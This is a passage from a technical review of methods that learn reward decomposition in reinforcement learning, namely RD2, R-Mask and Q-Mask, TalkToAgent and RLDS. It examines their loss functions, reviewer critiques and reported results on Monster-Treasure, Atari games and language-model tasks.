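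$$H(\hat s_i) \approx H(f(s)) + \sum_l \log m_{i,l}(s) \;\leq\; H(f(s)) + \log \sum_l m_{i,l}(s)$$

The term $H(f(s))$ doesn't depend on the mask, so they drop it and minimise

$$L_{\text{mini}} = \sum_{i=1}^K \log \sum_l m_{i,l}(s)$$

With mask values of 0 and 1 in Monster-Treasure and natural logarithms, the loss is $2\log 4 = 2.77$ for the intended split and $2\log 6 = 3.58$ for equal halves. The loss has no lower limit for everything-and-zero. If the values in the nearly empty mask add up to 0.01, the loss is $\log 6 + \log 0.01 = -2.81$, and it keeps falling as those values approach zero.

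Mask size is only a rough guide to how much information gets through. A coordinate multiplied by 0.1 still gives the exact position, because the next layer can multiply it by 10. The entropy rule doesn't apply to grid coordinates because they are discrete, and scaling a discrete quantity by any non-zero constant leaves its entropy unchanged.

A mask that depends on the state opens a larger loophole. Suppose a feature is always 1, and the mask multiplies it by 0.2 when the agent touches the monster and by 0.1 otherwise. The masked feature then shows whether the agent touched the monster, although the original feature carries no information about the monster. In principle, a channel could receive the entire reward through a single feature this way.

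### Two losses that keep the channels different

The remaining loss has to enforce the rule against containment, and Lin and colleagues offer two versions. One compares the masks directly, as a substitute for the conditional entropy $H(\hat s_i \mid \hat s_j)$:

$$L_{\text{div1}} = -\sum_{i \neq j} \log \sum_l \text{ReLU}\big(m_{i,l}(s) - m_{j,l}(s)\big)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0, so a feature counts only if channel $i$ uses it more than channel $j$ does. In the intended split, each channel has two coordinates that the other lacks, and the loss is $-2\log 2 = -1.39$. In all four unwanted splits in the table, one mask is nowhere larger than the other, so the inner sum is 0 and the loss is infinite.

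Training may be unable to leave such a split even if its loss is infinite. If the program adds a small constant to keep the logarithm finite, the ReLU gives the smaller mask no gradient to grow. The term for the opposite direction shrinks the smaller mask more, pushing the two masks further apart.

The other version tests whether one channel's features can predict another channel's sub-reward. For each ordered pair of channels, an extra network $g_{ij}$ learns to predict $r_i$ from $\hat s_j$, and the masks are adjusted to make its error large:

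$$L_{\text{div2}} = -\sum_{i \neq j} \log\, \min_{g_{ij}} \big(g_i(\hat s_i, a) - g_{ij}(\hat s_j, a)\big)^2$$

RD2 uses $L_{\text{div1}}$ for Monster-Treasure and $L_{\text{div2}}$ for Atari, where $L_{\text{div2}}$ worked better, possibly because learned features often overlap in content. If two features both encode the whole reward, each channel can use one of them and output $r/2$. The channels' masks don't overlap, so $L_{\text{div1}}$ counts the channels as different. $L_{\text{div2}}$ penalises this split heavily, because either channel's features predict the other's half exactly.

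With two channels and a correct total, $L_{\text{div2}}$ is low when neither channel's features are enough to predict the total. Since $r_1 = r - r_2$, and channel 2's features and the action determine $r_2$, the error in predicting $r_1$ from them is the same as the error in predicting the total. In Monster-Treasure, the agent's and the treasure's positions aren't enough to predict the monster penalty, so the mean squared error is at least $4 \times \tfrac{1}{25} \times \tfrac{24}{25} \approx 0.15$. In each unwanted split, at least one channel uses all six coordinates, so the error in predicting the total from that channel's features is 0.

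For fixed sub-states, $L_{\text{div2}}$ doesn't depend on how the two channels divide the reward. $L_{\text{sum}}$ depends only on their total, and $L_{\text{mini}}$ and $L_{\text{div1}}$ depend only on the masks. So no term in the two-channel loss penalizes moving a function of the agent's position between the parts. If training still leaves that function small, the cause must be the network's starting weights, its architecture or the way it is trained.

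### What reviewers questioned

Several reviewers doubted the approximations in *RD$^2$* (2020), according to the reviews that NeurIPS released. One pointed out that the rule $H(cX) = H(X) + \log|c|$ holds for a constant number $c$, whereas a mask multiplies each feature by a different value. In their reply, Lin and colleagues accepted that the rule fails when the mask depends on the state. They attributed this to the learned features, which may encode one thing in one frame and something else in the next. They sketched a fix that reorders the features in every state and then applies a fixed mask, but did not implement it because the idea still had flaws. The published paper notes that the approximation becomes exact if the mask is fixed.

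The same reviewer saw no reason for a ReLU to appear in an entropy, and another found that $L_{\text{div1}}$ was justified only by analogy with $L_{\text{mini}}$. Lin and colleagues explain the ReLU by starting with masks of 0s and 1s. With these masks, a variable adds to $H(\hat s_i \mid \hat s_j)$ only if channel $i$ includes it and channel $j$ doesn't, and the ReLU extends this condition to mask values between 0 and 1. This makes the formula plausible for independent variables but is not a derivation.

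For $L_{\text{div2}}$, the reviewers asked why a prediction error can be used in place of an entropy. The published answer is that the two are linked if the uncertainty about $r_i$ follows a suitable distribution, such as a normal distribution, whose entropy rises with the logarithm of its variance. Rewards in these games are mostly 0 with occasional jumps, so the assumption fits them poorly. If the treasure were worth 20 instead of 2, the variance of the reward would be 100 times as large, but its entropy would not change.

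After the reply, one NeurIPS reviewer still missed a mathematical derivation of both diversity terms. The others were mostly satisfied, and the NeurIPS meta-review asked for the clarifications and extra results to go into the final version. Among these was an ablation, an experiment that removes one loss at a time:

- Without $L_{\text{sum}}$, the agent learned from what amounted to random sub-rewards, and its performance fell dramatically.
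- Without $L_{\text{div2}}$, the reward split into equal halves and no longer helped the agent learn faster.
- Without $L_{\text{mini}}$, the agent's performance suffered mainly in the later part of training.

This suggests that on Atari the diversity loss has a larger effect than the preference for few features. The learning rates also support this, since the rate for $L_{\text{mini}}$ is 1,000 times smaller than the rate for $L_{\text{div2}}$ and 100,000 times smaller than the rate for $L_{\text{sum}}$. But the ablation compared how well agents played, so it doesn't measure how much each loss improves the accuracy of the parts.

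The approximations keep the added computation manageable. When a reviewer worried about the time spent estimating entropy, Lin and colleagues replied that RD2 trains at about 80% of the speed of Rainbow.

### Results on Monster-Treasure

Monster-Treasure is the clearest test of RD2 because the true parts of the reward are known and the network receives the six coordinates directly. Each channel's mask is a list of six trainable numbers that don't change with the state, so the mask can't carry hidden information about the state. Lin and colleagues trained on the total reward alone. The table lists the predictions they reported and adds the errors.

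| Event | True treasure and monster parts | Predicted parts | Errors of the parts | Error of the predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the treasure | 2, 0 | 1.85, 0.13 | −0.15, +0.13 | −0.01 |
| Agent touches the monster | 0, −2 | −0.14, −1.86 | −0.14, +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0.11, −0.15 | +0.11, −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Both at once | 2, −2 | 1.92, −1.84 | −0.08, +0.16 | +0.08 |

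RD2 clearly tells the double event from the empty step, although the agent receives 0 for both.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the method separates the two sub-rewards completely and that the errors in both converge to 0. The average squared error in the table is about 0.018, which would be hard to distinguish from 0 on a graph. But in every row, the two parts are wrong in opposite directions and the errors nearly cancel, so a part is off by 0.13 on average and the total by only 0.03.

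We would expect this if a small amount moves between the channels, since the loss penalises errors in the total but not such transfers. The amount isn't constant, because the treasure part is too high in the empty step and too low in the other three rows. It could be a function of the agent's position and action, but we can't tell from four predictions listed without positions.

A later method, R-Mask, shows a larger offset. It keeps the $L_{\text{mini}}$ term and adds a penalty on the sum of the mask values. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives R-Mask's predictions for a state with the treasure to the right of the agent and the monster to the left.

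| Action | Treasure part | Monster part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.288 | −0.290 | 1.998 |
| Down | 0.280 | −0.262 | 0.018 |
| Left | 0.287 | −2.189 | −1.902 |
| Up | 0.312 | −0.295 | 0.017 |

The treasure part is about 0.29 too high for every action, and the monster part is too low by a similar amount. This offset hardly affects comparisons between actions in this state, but it matters a great deal for an agent trained on the treasure part alone. If reaching the treasure ends the episode and every other step gives a reward of about 0.29, then with $\gamma = 0.9$, avoiding the treasure forever gives a return of $0.29/(1-0.9) = 2.9$, while taking it at once gives 2.29.

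When the coordinates are known and rewards are rare, a correction after training could remove such an offset. For each agent position and action, it would take the median of the treasure channel's output over all treasure positions. The true treasure reward is 0 for nearly all of these positions, so the median estimates the misplaced amount, which can then be moved to the monster channel. An agent that learns from pixels can't use this correction directly because it has no list of treasure positions.

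RD2's masks converged to the intended sub-states, except that the values for the agent's coordinates were non-zero in both channels but much larger in one. Lin and colleagues attribute this to $L_{\text{div1}}$, and a small calculation supports their explanation. If one channel lowers its two mask values for the agent from 1 to 0.2, $L_{\text{div1}}$ falls from −1.39 to −1.97 and $L_{\text{mini}}$ from 2.77 to 2.26. The predictions need not get worse, because the network can scale the coordinates back up. A channel can therefore depend strongly on a variable even when its mask value for that variable is low.

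### Sub-rewards in *UpNDown* and *Gopher*

In the Atari game *UpNDown*, the player drives a car and scores by jumping on other cars and collecting flags. In *Gopher*, a farmer protects carrots by catching a gopher and filling the holes it digs. Lin and colleagues trained two channels on each game and show two examples of every event.

| Game and event | Reward | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
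| *UpNDown*, jumping on a car | 2 | 1.68 and 1.98 | 0.34 and 0.03 |
| *UpNDown*, hitting a flag | 3 | 0.13 and 0.35 | 2.85 and 2.78 |
| *Gopher*, filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.12 and 0.11 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| *Gopher*, catching the gopher | 0.8 | 0.21 and 0.24 | 0.61 and 0.59 |

The split in *UpNDown* is fairly clean, with 83% to 99% of the predicted reward in the main channel. In *Gopher*, the reward of 0.8 for catching a gopher is divided, with about 0.2 in channel 1 and 0.6 in another channel. Channel 1 is supposedly for filled holes, but its output is about twice as large for a caught gopher as for a filled hole. A hole filled in the same step can't explain this, because the total would then be 0.95. If a designer set channel 1's weight to 0 to stop rewarding filled holes, the reward for catching a gopher would wrongly drop from 0.8 to about 0.6.

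These examples are also easier to separate than the two zeros in Monster-Treasure. The two events in each game have different rewards, so a short program could label them from the size of the reward. A harder test would use events worth the same amount, or steps in which both happen. The size of the reward could also be used to check the split over a whole game, which would be more informative than checking eight selected steps.

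Saliency maps give some evidence of what each channel responds to. In *Gopher*, channel 1's map highlights the ground when the farmer fills a hole, and channel 2's highlights the gopher, which matches the main reward each channel predicts. In *UpNDown*, Lin and colleagues describe channel 1 as responding to flags and channel 2 to cars, but the sub-rewards are the other way round. Channel order is arbitrary, so this mismatch doesn't matter if the maps and sub-rewards come from different training runs. If they come from the same run, either a label is wrong or each channel responds most to the object whose reward the other channel predicts.

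### How many channels?

All of RD2's published experiments use two channels. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what would happen with more channels than reward sources, and whether the extra channels would stay empty.

The definition doesn't allow a channel with no features, because an empty sub-state is a subset of every other. With three channels in Monster-Treasure, the smallest permitted split keeps the four coordinates in each of the intended channels and gives the third channel one coordinate of the treasure and one of the monster, for a total of $4 + 4 + 2 = 10$ units. The third channel must then output an invented sub-reward that depends on both of its coordinates, such as $u(\text{treasure}_x) + v(\text{monster}_x)$. To keep the total reward correct, the treasure channel subtracts $u$ and the monster channel subtracts $v$.

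$L_{\text{div2}}$ makes this worse. The monster channel's features can't predict $u$, so a larger $u$ increases the prediction error, which lowers $L_{\text{div2}}$. If the channels cancel exactly, multiplying $u$ and $v$ by a large number lowers $L_{\text{div2}}$ without limit and leaves $L_{\text{sum}}$ at 0. This can't happen with two channels, because the prediction error can't exceed the variance of the total reward. In practice, large amounts are hard to cancel exactly, so $L_{\text{sum}}$ would somewhat limit the size of $u$ and $v$.

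With too few channels, some causes have to share one. Suppose Monster-Treasure also has a key that gives a reward when the agent reaches it. With two channels, any two of the three causes could share a channel. The total is 6 + 4 units whichever two are combined, so compactness doesn't favour any pairing. $L_{\text{div2}}$ does distinguish the pairings if the rewards differ in size. It favours those in which both channels account for a substantial share of the reward's variance, whether or not the combined causes have anything in common.

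Lin and colleagues told the reviewers that using more than two channels improved performance in environments with more than two sources of reward, and left choosing the number automatically to future work. Their experiments with DRDRL, the earlier method that splits predicted returns, show that game scores are a poor guide to the right number. Three channels did better than two in some games, including *Seaquest* and *UpNDown*, but about the same or slightly worse in simpler ones such as *Gopher* and *Asterix*. Lin and colleagues suggest that three channels suit games with more complicated rules. But they later named only two sources of reward in *UpNDown*, cars and flags, so the third channel may have helped for some reason other than matching a third source.

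## Do causal criteria produce better parts?

RD2 keeps a feature if it helps predict a sub-reward, even if it doesn't cause that sub-reward. In an Atari game, for example, the on-screen score rises whenever the agent earns a reward, so a network may rely on the digits even though changing them would earn the agent nothing. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues) tries to exclude such features with a causal model of the task. Its main aim is to explain an agent's actions, but one of its two methods, R-Mask, also learns sub-rewards from the total reward.

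### Causes and interventions

A structural causal model is a list of variables with one equation for each, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and some chance. Lu and colleagues use three equations:

$$s = f_S(\alpha,\beta,u_S),\qquad a = f_A(\alpha,u_A),\qquad r = f_R(\alpha,a,u_R)$$

In *Gopher*, the causal factors $\alpha$ include the positions of the farmer, the gopher and the holes. The non-causal factors $\beta$, such as the displayed score, appear only in the equation for $s$, so they change how the screen looks but not the agent's action or reward. The $u$ terms represent independent random noise.

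An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. Overwriting the score in *Gopher* with 9,999 would not change the 0.15 earned for filling a hole. Moving the gopher across the garden would make the farmer's next blow miss and earn nothing instead of 0.8. Recorded play separates these cases less clearly, because both the score digits and the gopher's position correlate with rewards.

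### Sufficiency, sparsity and orthogonality

As in RD2, an encoder turns the image into features, and each channel's mask selects a sub-state $\hat s_i$ from them. Lu and colleagues want the features to stay the same when somebody intervenes on $\beta$, and they set three requirements for the sub-states:

- Sufficiency: the sub-states contain everything needed to predict the reward. When the sub-rewards are unknown, this means a small reconstruction loss, as in RD2.
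- Sparsity: each sub-state reveals as little as possible about the rest of the state, so the conditional entropy $H(s \mid \hat s_i)$ is high.
- Orthogonality: the sub-states have little in common, so their mutual information $I(\hat s_i;\hat s_j) = H(\hat s_i) - H(\hat s_i \mid \hat s_j)$ is low. This measures how much one sub-state reveals about another.

In Monster-Treasure, the number of coordinates in the sub-states indicates sparsity, and the number they share indicates orthogonality. All the splits in the table add up to the total, so they predict it equally well.

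| Split | Coordinates used, both channels | Coordinates shared |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 |
| Equal halves | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 |
| A function of the agent's position added and subtracted | 6 + 2 = 8 | 2 |
| Everything and zero | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 |

The everything-and-zero split beats the intended split on both counts. Lu and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest adding another objective, such as requiring each sub-state to carry information about its own sub-reward, which is impossible if that sub-reward is always 0. But their published algorithm for R-Mask doesn't include such an objective.

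The entropy estimates may still exclude the trivial split, in which one component gets everything and the other gets zero. They follow RD2's approximations, including one in which the estimate of $H(\hat s_i \mid \hat s_j)$ falls to minus infinity if mask $i$ is nowhere larger than mask $j$. With that formula, the trivial split's estimated mutual information is infinite, although the true value is 0. The approximation would then enforce RD2's rule against containment, which is not among the stated requirements.

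### R-Mask and Q-Mask

R-Mask has to learn the sub-rewards, while Q-Mask receives them from the environment. The table also lists simpler versions that Lu and colleagues trained for comparison.

| Method | Sub-rewards | What reads the masked features | Sparsity and orthogonality losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Mask | Learned from the total | Reward predictors | Yes |
| R-Mask Lite | Learned from the total | Reward predictors | No |
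| RD-pred-u | Learned from the total | No masks | No |
| Q-Mask | Supplied | Action values | Yes |
| Q-Mask Lite | Supplied | Action values | No |
| RD | Supplied | No masks | No |

An R-Mask agent plays by the global action and stores its experience. On Atari, it updates its encoder, reward predictors and masks every 20 steps, and applies the orthogonality loss every 100 steps. It also trains its action values in two ways. One update fits their sum to the observed total reward, and the other fits each channel's action value to that channel's estimated sub-reward $\hat r_i$:

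$$\hat r_i + \gamma Q_i(s',a^*) - Q_i(s,a) \;\to\; 0$$

Here $a^*$ is the global action in the next state. The action values take the full state as input, so a bad mask doesn't remove any information from it. Because of this and the update on the true total, an R-Mask agent can play well even if its split is poor.

The smallest sub-state that is sufficient for a sub-reward is not always sufficient for its sub-value. Q-Mask computes each channel's action value from only that channel's masked features, so the mask must keep the features needed to predict future reward as well as the next reward. In Monster-Treasure, for example, the treasure reward doesn't depend on the monster, but the treasure sub-value does, because the global action avoids the monster. If the monster's position forces a two-step detour, discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$ reduces the value of a treasure from 2 to $0.9^2 \times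 2 = 1.62$.

Lu and colleagues report learning from masked action values only when the sub-rewards are supplied. They leave to future work the harder case, in which the agent must also learn the sub-rewards. They warn that poor masks can lead to a poor policy, which then collects experience that doesn't help improve the masks.

### Changing the amplitude and keeping the phase

Lu and colleagues alter the game images with a Fourier transform to make the encoder ignore the score. The transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The method relies on earlier work that found an image's meaningful content mostly in the phase and its low-level statistics in the amplitude.

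For a game image $s$, the program draws an image $s'$ from a set without the displayed score and mixes the two amplitudes:

$$\hat A(s) = (1-\lambda)\,A(s) + \lambda\,A(s')$$

The weight $\lambda$ is random, up to a chosen limit. The program combines $\hat A(s)$ with the original phase of $s$ and turns the result back into an image. The encoder then learns to give the original and altered images similar features.

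This step depends on outside knowledge, because somebody has to decide that the score is irrelevant and supply images without it. Lu and colleagues say that domain knowledge gives access to non-causal factors. It is sound to ignore the score, but not every on-screen display. *Seaquest* shows an oxygen gauge, and an encoder that learned to ignore it would lose a variable that the submarine's survival depends on.

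The alteration also only loosely matches an intervention on the score. For example, a row of four pixels might be (1, 0, 0, 0.5), where the 1 is the farmer and the 0.5 is the score. Without the score, the row is (1, 0, 0, 0). Combining the amplitude of that row with the phase of the original gives about (0.95, −0.22, 0.05, 0.22). The score is fainter but still present, and the farmer and the empty pixels have changed too. This is with $\lambda = 1$, and a smaller $\lambda$ removes even less of the score. Painting over the digits, or replacing them with random ones, would be closer to the causal model and would need the same knowledge.

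### Masks in Monster-Treasure

Lu and colleagues tested both methods on a $4 \times 4$ version of Monster-Treasure, where the correct masks are known. They scored each method by how far its masks deviated from the correct ones, and counted scores below 1 as effective.

| Method | Sub-rewards | Mask score | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Mask | Supplied | 0.507 ± 0.302 | 1.97 |
| R-Mask | Learned from the total | 1.913 ± 1.133 | 2.00 |

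Q-Mask's masks converged to the ideal ones, while R-Mask's treasure mask still let through some of the monster's coordinates. Lu and colleagues conclude that feeding the masked features to the agent helps. But Q-Mask also had the true sub-rewards, which alone could explain the difference.

R-Mask had the higher average return. It reached 2, the value of the treasure, despite inaccurate masks and sub-rewards that were off by about 0.3 in the published example. Lu and colleagues attribute Q-Mask's slightly lower return to early training, when an unfinished mask can hide information the agent needs. The missing monster coordinates in the treasure channel may also contribute.

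Lin and colleagues report that RD2's masks converged to the intended sub-states in this game without supplied sub-rewards, so the total reward alone can be enough to learn good masks. The two groups used different training procedures, so comparing their results doesn't show that RD2 is the better method. But the comparison also gives no evidence that the causal criteria improve on RD2's in this game, the only task where both methods can be checked against a known answer.

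### Atari results from the total alone

Lu and colleagues used two Atari games, *Gopher* with two channels and *MsPacman* with three. In their version of *MsPacman*, a dot earns 0.25, an energy pill earns 1, and each ghost earns 5 while the pill makes it edible.

They measured fidelity, sparsity, orthogonality and performance. Fidelity is how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked features as from the full ones. The sparsity score is the share of the state that gets through the masks, and the orthogonality score is meant to measure how much the masks overlap, so lower is better for both. Performance is the highest game score the agent reached, in the scaled units of the rewards.

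| Measure | *Gopher*, R-Mask | *Gopher*, R-Mask Lite | *MsPacman*, R-Mask | *MsPacman*, R-Mask Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 84.6% | 79.9% | 65.8% | 88.2% |
| Sparsity score | 0.106 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.932 |
| Orthogonality score | 9.43 | 2.8 | −8.449 | 32.74 |
| Performance | 14.54 ± 2.04 | 12.48 ± 0.83 | 27.86 ± 0.59 | 29.65 ± 0.16 |

The sparsity and orthogonality losses made the masks smaller in both games. In *Gopher*, the smaller masks also preserved more of the agent's decisions, so they evidently kept useful features. In *MsPacman*, fidelity and performance both fell. R-Mask Lite's high fidelity in *MsPacman* is less impressive than it looks, because a mask that lets everything through has 100% fidelity.

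The orthogonality scores are hard to interpret. The appendix formula, $(|\hat s_i| + |\hat s_j| - |\hat s_i \cap \hat s_j|)/|s|$, gives the size of the two masks' union, not their overlap. It also can't be negative, so the score of −8.449 must come from some other calculation.

None of these measures compares the learned sub-rewards with the true ones. Lu and colleagues make that comparison in an example from *Gopher*, where the farmer catches the gopher and fills a hole at the same time, for a reward of 0.95. R-Mask predicted 0.827 for the gopher and 0.199 for the hole, against true values of 0.8 and 0.15. The split is cleaner than those in RD2's published examples from the game, which are easier because each shows a single event, but this is only one step of one game.

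One step earlier in the same scene, the agent preferred moving left to moving left while striking. The gopher channel's value was higher for moving left by $0.882 - 0.486 = 0.396$, while the ground channel's was lower by $0.73 - 0.683 = 0.047$. These differences show that the gopher was the reason for the preference, and the gopher channel's mask adds to this explanation by showing where on the screen the relevant features are.

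In *MsPacman*, the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rewards violate additivity, since Pacman can eat a ghost only after eating a pill. But if the state shows whether the ghosts are edible, the reward at each step is still a sum. While they are edible, eating a ghost earns 5, eating another pill earns 1, doing both at once earns 6 and doing neither earns 0, so $6 - 1 - 5 + 0 = 0$. A more likely cause is that the two rewards follow each other closely and share features.

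The dots were the hardest part to predict. With a squared error, missing a ghost adds $(5/0.25)^2 = 400$ times as much to the loss as missing a dot, so training does little to correct an error on a single dot.

### Comparison with a plain reward predictor

RD-pred-u is the most direct test of whether the causal criteria help when only the total reward is known. It has one reward predictor per channel, and each predictor reads the full state. The predictors are trained only to make their predictions add up to the total, which doesn't exclude trivial splits.

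Lu and colleagues found that R-Mask's masks in *Gopher* covered the farmer and the gopher, while heat maps of RD-pred-u's predictions highlighted a passing bird or had no clear focus. They conclude that a method needs explicit objectives to match sub-rewards with parts of the environment. This agrees with the theory, but they compared learned masks with heat maps computed after training, and they didn't report how accurate RD-pred-u's sub-rewards were.

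RD-pred-u reached a game score of 13.78 ± 0.21 in *Gopher*, against 14.54 ± 2.04 for R-Mask. The difference is smaller than the spread of R-Mask's results. RD, which had the true sub-rewards, reached 15.62 ± 1.58.

A separate table of scores after 10 million steps ranks the methods differently. R-Mask scored 8,671 in *Gopher* and 6,962 in *MsPacman*, RD scored 7,881 and 5,810, and an agent without any decomposition scored 8,338 and 6,132. Lu and colleagues call this a rough comparison. Since RD is ahead of R-Mask in one *Gopher* result and behind in the other, these scores don't establish which is better.

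### Atari results with supplied sub-rewards

When the environment supplied the sub-rewards, the same losses had erratic effects. In *Gopher*, Q-Mask's masks let through more of the state than Q-Mask Lite's (sparsity scores of 0.782 and 0.468), although a sparsity loss should make them let through less. In *MsPacman*, Q-Mask's sparsity score was 0.00034, so its masks blocked almost all of the state, and its performance was 19.75, about a third below Q-Mask Lite's 29.94.

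Even correct sub-rewards therefore don't guarantee useful masks on images. Learning both the masks and the sub-rewards, a problem Lu and colleagues leave open, is likely to be even harder.

Another test with supplied sub-rewards supports splitting the reward rather than the predicted return. In a *Gopher* scene where the farmer had just filled a hole, a heat map of the ground channel's action value highlighted the scoreboard. Lu and colleagues then added a network that predicts each sub-reward. Its heat map covered the farmer and part of the ground, which was closer to the cause but not precise. With this network added, the agent's performance fell by 7.62%.

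### What "causal" adds to RD2

Apart from the image intervention, the criteria for learning a split are close to RD2's. Sufficiency for the reward is the same reconstruction loss. Sparsity is RD2's preference for compact sub-states in another form, because a sub-state computed from $s$ without randomness satisfies

$$H(s \mid \hat s_i) = H(s) - H(\hat s_i)$$

and $H(s)$ doesn't depend on the mask. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation leads back to RD2's objective. Orthogonality combines two of RD2's aims, since lowering $H(\hat s_i) - H(\hat s_i \mid \hat s_j)$ means making a sub-state compact and making it differ from the others.

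The intervention is the main new element for learning a split, but no version drops only the intervention, so the experiments don't show whether it is responsible for any of R-Mask's advantages. R-Mask Lite drops sparsity and orthogonality, and RD-pred-u drops the masks along with all the criteria.

Lu and colleagues intervene only on a factor they already know to be irrelevant. A causal model could offer more if they also intervened on the causes themselves. For example, moving a monster that always sits on the treasure would give new information about the split. This requires a simulator that lets researchers move objects and, for Atari images, knowledge of what the objects are.

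### Later work

A search in October 2026 found no method from 2025 or 2026 that learns sub-rewards from the environment's total alone. The closest recent work starts with known reward parts. *SLAC* (2025) trains robots on rewards with several given terms, such as reaching a place, avoiding collisions and holding an object upright. It can learn from data which parts of the robot's action affect each term, so that each term's action value can depend only on those parts. Terzolo and colleagues divide a reward among a fixed list of subtasks.

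The project page of the Hamburg work, *Causal and Language-Based RL Interpretability*, lists a 2025 paper on how well language models can reason about an agent's behaviour, but no follow-up that learns sub-rewards and masked action values together. Demand for such a method may be limited, because research on explaining agents usually starts with parts that people already understand. Saulières describes reward decomposition in that field as splitting the reward into comprehensible types, and several works in the survey combine it with other explanations.

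## What changes when the reward is program code or a learned preference model?

Every method so far learns from reward numbers and the states in which the agent received them. Some rewards come with more information. A programmer's reward function has source code, a language model's attempt at a task produces text that others can read, and a learned preference model is trained on many people's comparisons. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite reward code as separate parts. Terzolo and colleagues have a language model grade its own attempts, subtask by subtask. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracts many directions of preference from comparisons, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses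 them to separate relevant features from spurious ones.

| Method | Given | Output | Who chooses the components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Reward code and a description of the system | Code that returns named parts | A language model, guided by the terms in the code |
| Terzolo and colleagues | One reward per attempt, the attempt's text and a list of subtasks | A share of the reward for each subtask | Designers write the list, and the model assigns the shares |
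| Luo and colleagues | Pairs of responses with the preferred one marked | One score per direction | A statistical procedure |
| Yang and colleagues | The same kind of pairs | One reward and two blocks of features | Designers define the two blocks, and training fills them |

### Rewriting the reward's source code

TalkToAgent answers plain-language questions about a trained agent. One of its language models, the coder, receives the reward function's Python code and a description of the system. The coder is prompted to write a new function that returns several parts instead of one number, and to give each part a short name.

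Kim and colleagues tried this on four connected water tanks. The agent sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels, and its reward is

$$r_t = -\big[100\,e_1^2 + 100\,e_2^2 + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1}\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors in the two levels and $u_t$ is the pair of pump voltages, all on normalized scales. If the errors are 0.1 and 0.05 and the voltages change by 0.3 and 0.1, the parts of the reward are −1, −0.25 and −0.1, for a total of −1.35. An error of 0.116 in the second tank alone would give almost the same total, but you can immediately tell the two cases apart from the parts computed in the code.

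TalkToAgent then simulates the agent's future and tracks each part of the reward over time. In one example, this showed that the agent corrected the second tank first and accepted some penalty for moving the pumps.

The code limits how the reward can be split but doesn't determine a single split. The last term is a sum over two pumps, so four parts would fit the code just as well as three. Two parts would also fit, with both tanks in one part. The language model split the reward into three. Some reward code isn't a sum of terms, for example when it multiplies two terms or caps their total. The coder's prompt still calls for separate parts and gives no instructions for this case.

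TalkToAgent checks a rewritten reward by running its code. If the code crashes, another language model reads the error message and suggests a correction, and the coder tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Kim and colleagues write that an evaluator also judges whether the code does what it should, but the evaluator prompt they publish mentions only new control policies. They also tested code generation only on policies, so they give no error rate for rewritten rewards.

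Running the code catches crashes but not wrong splits, such as a function that omits the pump term. A better test would compare the sum of the parts with the original reward on a few thousand recorded steps, which takes seconds because both functions are available. Kim and colleagues don't report such a test. A function that returns the whole reward as "tank 1" and zeros for the other parts would still pass this comparison. To catch that, a program could change the second tank's error and check that only the second part changes.

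TalkToAgent needs the reward code as input and has no alternative method for when the code is unavailable. A language model could still propose components from a description of the task, but the recorded rewards would be the only way to check them, and many different splits fit those rewards equally well.

### Dividing a language model's reward among subtasks

Terzolo and colleagues start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for training language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training uses that one number to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt more or less likely. In a simulated science experiment, one attempt might fail to collect the right objects while another collects them but misreads the result, and GRPO would give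 both the same advantage if both earned a reward of 0.4.

In Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks (RLDS), the model grades each of its attempts from 1 to 5 on every subtask in a fixed list. With $R_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$ and $g_{i,k}$ for its grade on subtask $k$, the subtask's share is

$$r_{i,k} = R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}$$

If every grade is 1, the subtasks get equal shares. The shares always add up to $R_i$, so the model can't raise its reward by grading itself generously.

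Suppose the two attempts form a group, with grades for collecting and interpreting of (1, 5) and (5, 1). Their shares are (0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0). Subtracting each subtask's average share, 0.2, gives advantages of (−0.2, +0.2) and (+0.2, −0.2). The model also identifies the step that decided each subtask, and RLDS concentrates the subtask's advantage around that step. In the second attempt, training encourages the text near the collecting and discourages the text near the misreading.

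It matters which steps are named as decisive for each subtask. RLDS multiplies each subtask's advantage by a fixed importance weight, and with equal weights the subtask advantages add up to the ordinary GRPO advantage divided by the number of subtasks. If the decisive steps are also the same for every subtask, the decomposition changes only the scale.

A subtask's share is also a poor measure of how well the model did it. For example, two attempts might each earn 1, with grades of (5, 5) and (5, 1). The first subtask went equally well in both, but its share is 0.5 in the first attempt and 1 in the second. If an attempt earns 0, every share is 0 whatever the grades. So when an attempt fails in FrozenLake, a grid game where the model earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the grades can't show which skill failed.

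Terzolo and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks and compared the best validation rewards with those of plain GRPO:

| Task | Relative gain over GRPO | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 26.7% ± 4.8% | −10.9% |
| FrozenLake | 11.7% ± 3.8% | +139.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 1.9% ± 5.1% | +125.9% |
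| DeepResearch (long research reports) | 0.7% ± 1.7% | +64.0% |

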